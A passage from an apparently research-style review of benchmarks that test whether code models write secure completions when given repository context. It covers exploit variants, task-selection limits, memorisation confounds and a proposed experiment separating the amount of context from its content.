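To estimate how often this happens, Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the completions that had withstood the original. If the same proportion applied to every task and context, the secure pass rate would fall from 12.6% to 11.7% with the target file alone and from 18.1% to 16.8% with the source-sink slice. The gain from slicing would shrink slightly, from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points. It would change more if one context produced partial checks more often than the other, but the published total isn't broken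 down by context.

A more persistent search for exploits finds more of them. *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing vulnerabilities, keeps attacking each repaired program after the first exploit has failed. In 41% of runs, it found another way to trigger the same vulnerability. That rate doesn't apply directly to completions, because a repair aimed at one known exploit may be narrower than code written without knowledge of any. Still, exploit variants written in advance probably miss weaknesses that an attacker who studied the finished code would find. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) suggests a middle option that takes less effort, in which a fuzzer starts from the original exploit and explores similar inputs.

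Each of these tests looks for only one type of flaw. If a retrieved function leads the model to write a password to a log, a buffer overflow exploit won't reveal it.

### What the tasks leave out

Because every CASE-BENCH and SecRepoBench task comes from a past mistake, the benchmarks can't be used to estimate how often context matters in ordinary code. They also favour mistakes with compact fixes. Yu and colleagues excluded fixes that changed more than ten files, and only 488 of their 1,236 records passed the first screening. Shen and colleagues required a fix within one function. A flaw in the design of a whole login system would fail both criteria, although context from the wider project might help most with flaws of that kind. The CASE-BENCH team chose its tasks without looking at any model's output, so it didn't select them to favour or disadvantage a particular retriever.

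Another limit is that models in these experiments can edit only the masked region. If `take_bytes` is unsafe, they have to work around it, even though a programmer could change it. In 51 CASE-BENCH tasks, the developers had changed other files too. An independent reviewer tried to write a secure solution inside the masked region for every task, without seeing the developers' fix, and succeeded for 143 of 145. For the other two, the developers' own version of the region was enough. The tasks are therefore solvable, and the tests accept more than one solution. No one has tested whether context would help more if models could edit the whole project.

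The tests may also misjudge code that nobody anticipated. Shen and colleagues say they assume that tests built around the old code will also work for new code. In a manual audit of CASE-BENCH completions, reviewers agreed with 95.7% of the automatic verdicts.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, and it could distort the measured effect of context in either direction. A model that has memorised the fix can reproduce it without the safeguard in the prompt, which would make context look less useful. But including more of the project might also make the model more likely to reproduce the memorised fix, which would make context look more useful.

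After renaming variables, Shen and colleagues found no more word-for-word copies of the original code. A model could still have remembered the logic and used the new name. In CASE-BENCH, the rewritten tasks gave similar secure pass rates, and the ranking of the methods didn't change when the team excluded completions that closely resembled the vulnerable or fixed code. The team also looked separately at the 19 tasks from 2024 or later, which agreed with the rest. But for a secure pass rate near 12.6%, the sampling error with 19 tasks is about

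√(0.126 × 0.874 / 19) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 points, more than the whole gain from source-sink slicing. Models released in 2025 and 2026 may have trained on fixes from 2024 anyway. These checks make it unlikely that copying explains the main results, but they can't exclude a smaller influence.

### The smallest experiment that would isolate the amount of context

No published experiment separates the amount of context from its content at every level. *SECODEPLT* came close to adding context in steps, and Yu and colleagues used irrelevant code of equal length as a control, though not for each context length. A combination of the two would need seven prompts per task:

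| Level | Real prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function with the gap | None |
| 2 | Level 1 and the rest of the target file | Level 1 and equally long irrelevant code |
| 3 | Level 2 and 8,000 tokens from the repository | Level 2 and 8,000 irrelevant tokens |
| 4 | Level 3 and another 24,000 tokens from the repository | Level 3 and 24,000 irrelevant tokens |

Each real prompt contains everything in the one before it, so moving up a level only adds code. The irrelevant code in each control should come from an unrelated project in the same language, contain no security checks, and occupy the same positions as the code it replaces. Comparing a control with the real prompt one level lower then measures the effect of length, and comparing it with the real prompt at its own level measures the effect of the repository code's content. For example, if secure completions became rarer from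 level 3 to level 4 but not with the level 4 control, the repository code would have caused the drop, not the length of the prompt.

The task descriptions must be the same at all context levels and must not reveal facts from other files. For each completion, researchers would record whether it failed to build, failed a functional test, could be attacked with the exploit or a variant of it, or passed every check. Publishing these outcomes by task would let readers calculate any of the competing rates and see which completions changed from broken to exploitable.

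The difficult part is finding enough tasks. Since the number needed grows with the square of the precision, lowering the CASE-BENCH study's detection limit from 5.6 to 3 points would take roughly

145 × (5.6 / 3)² ≈ 505 tasks

from a correspondingly larger set of projects. Testing fewer comparisons would reduce that somewhat. With six models and three runs, 505 tasks and seven prompts would require about 64,000 completions, fewer than the 98,730 that Yu and colleagues generated for their comparisons and edits. Building the tasks would take longer, since each old version of a project takes several hours of expert work to get running again.
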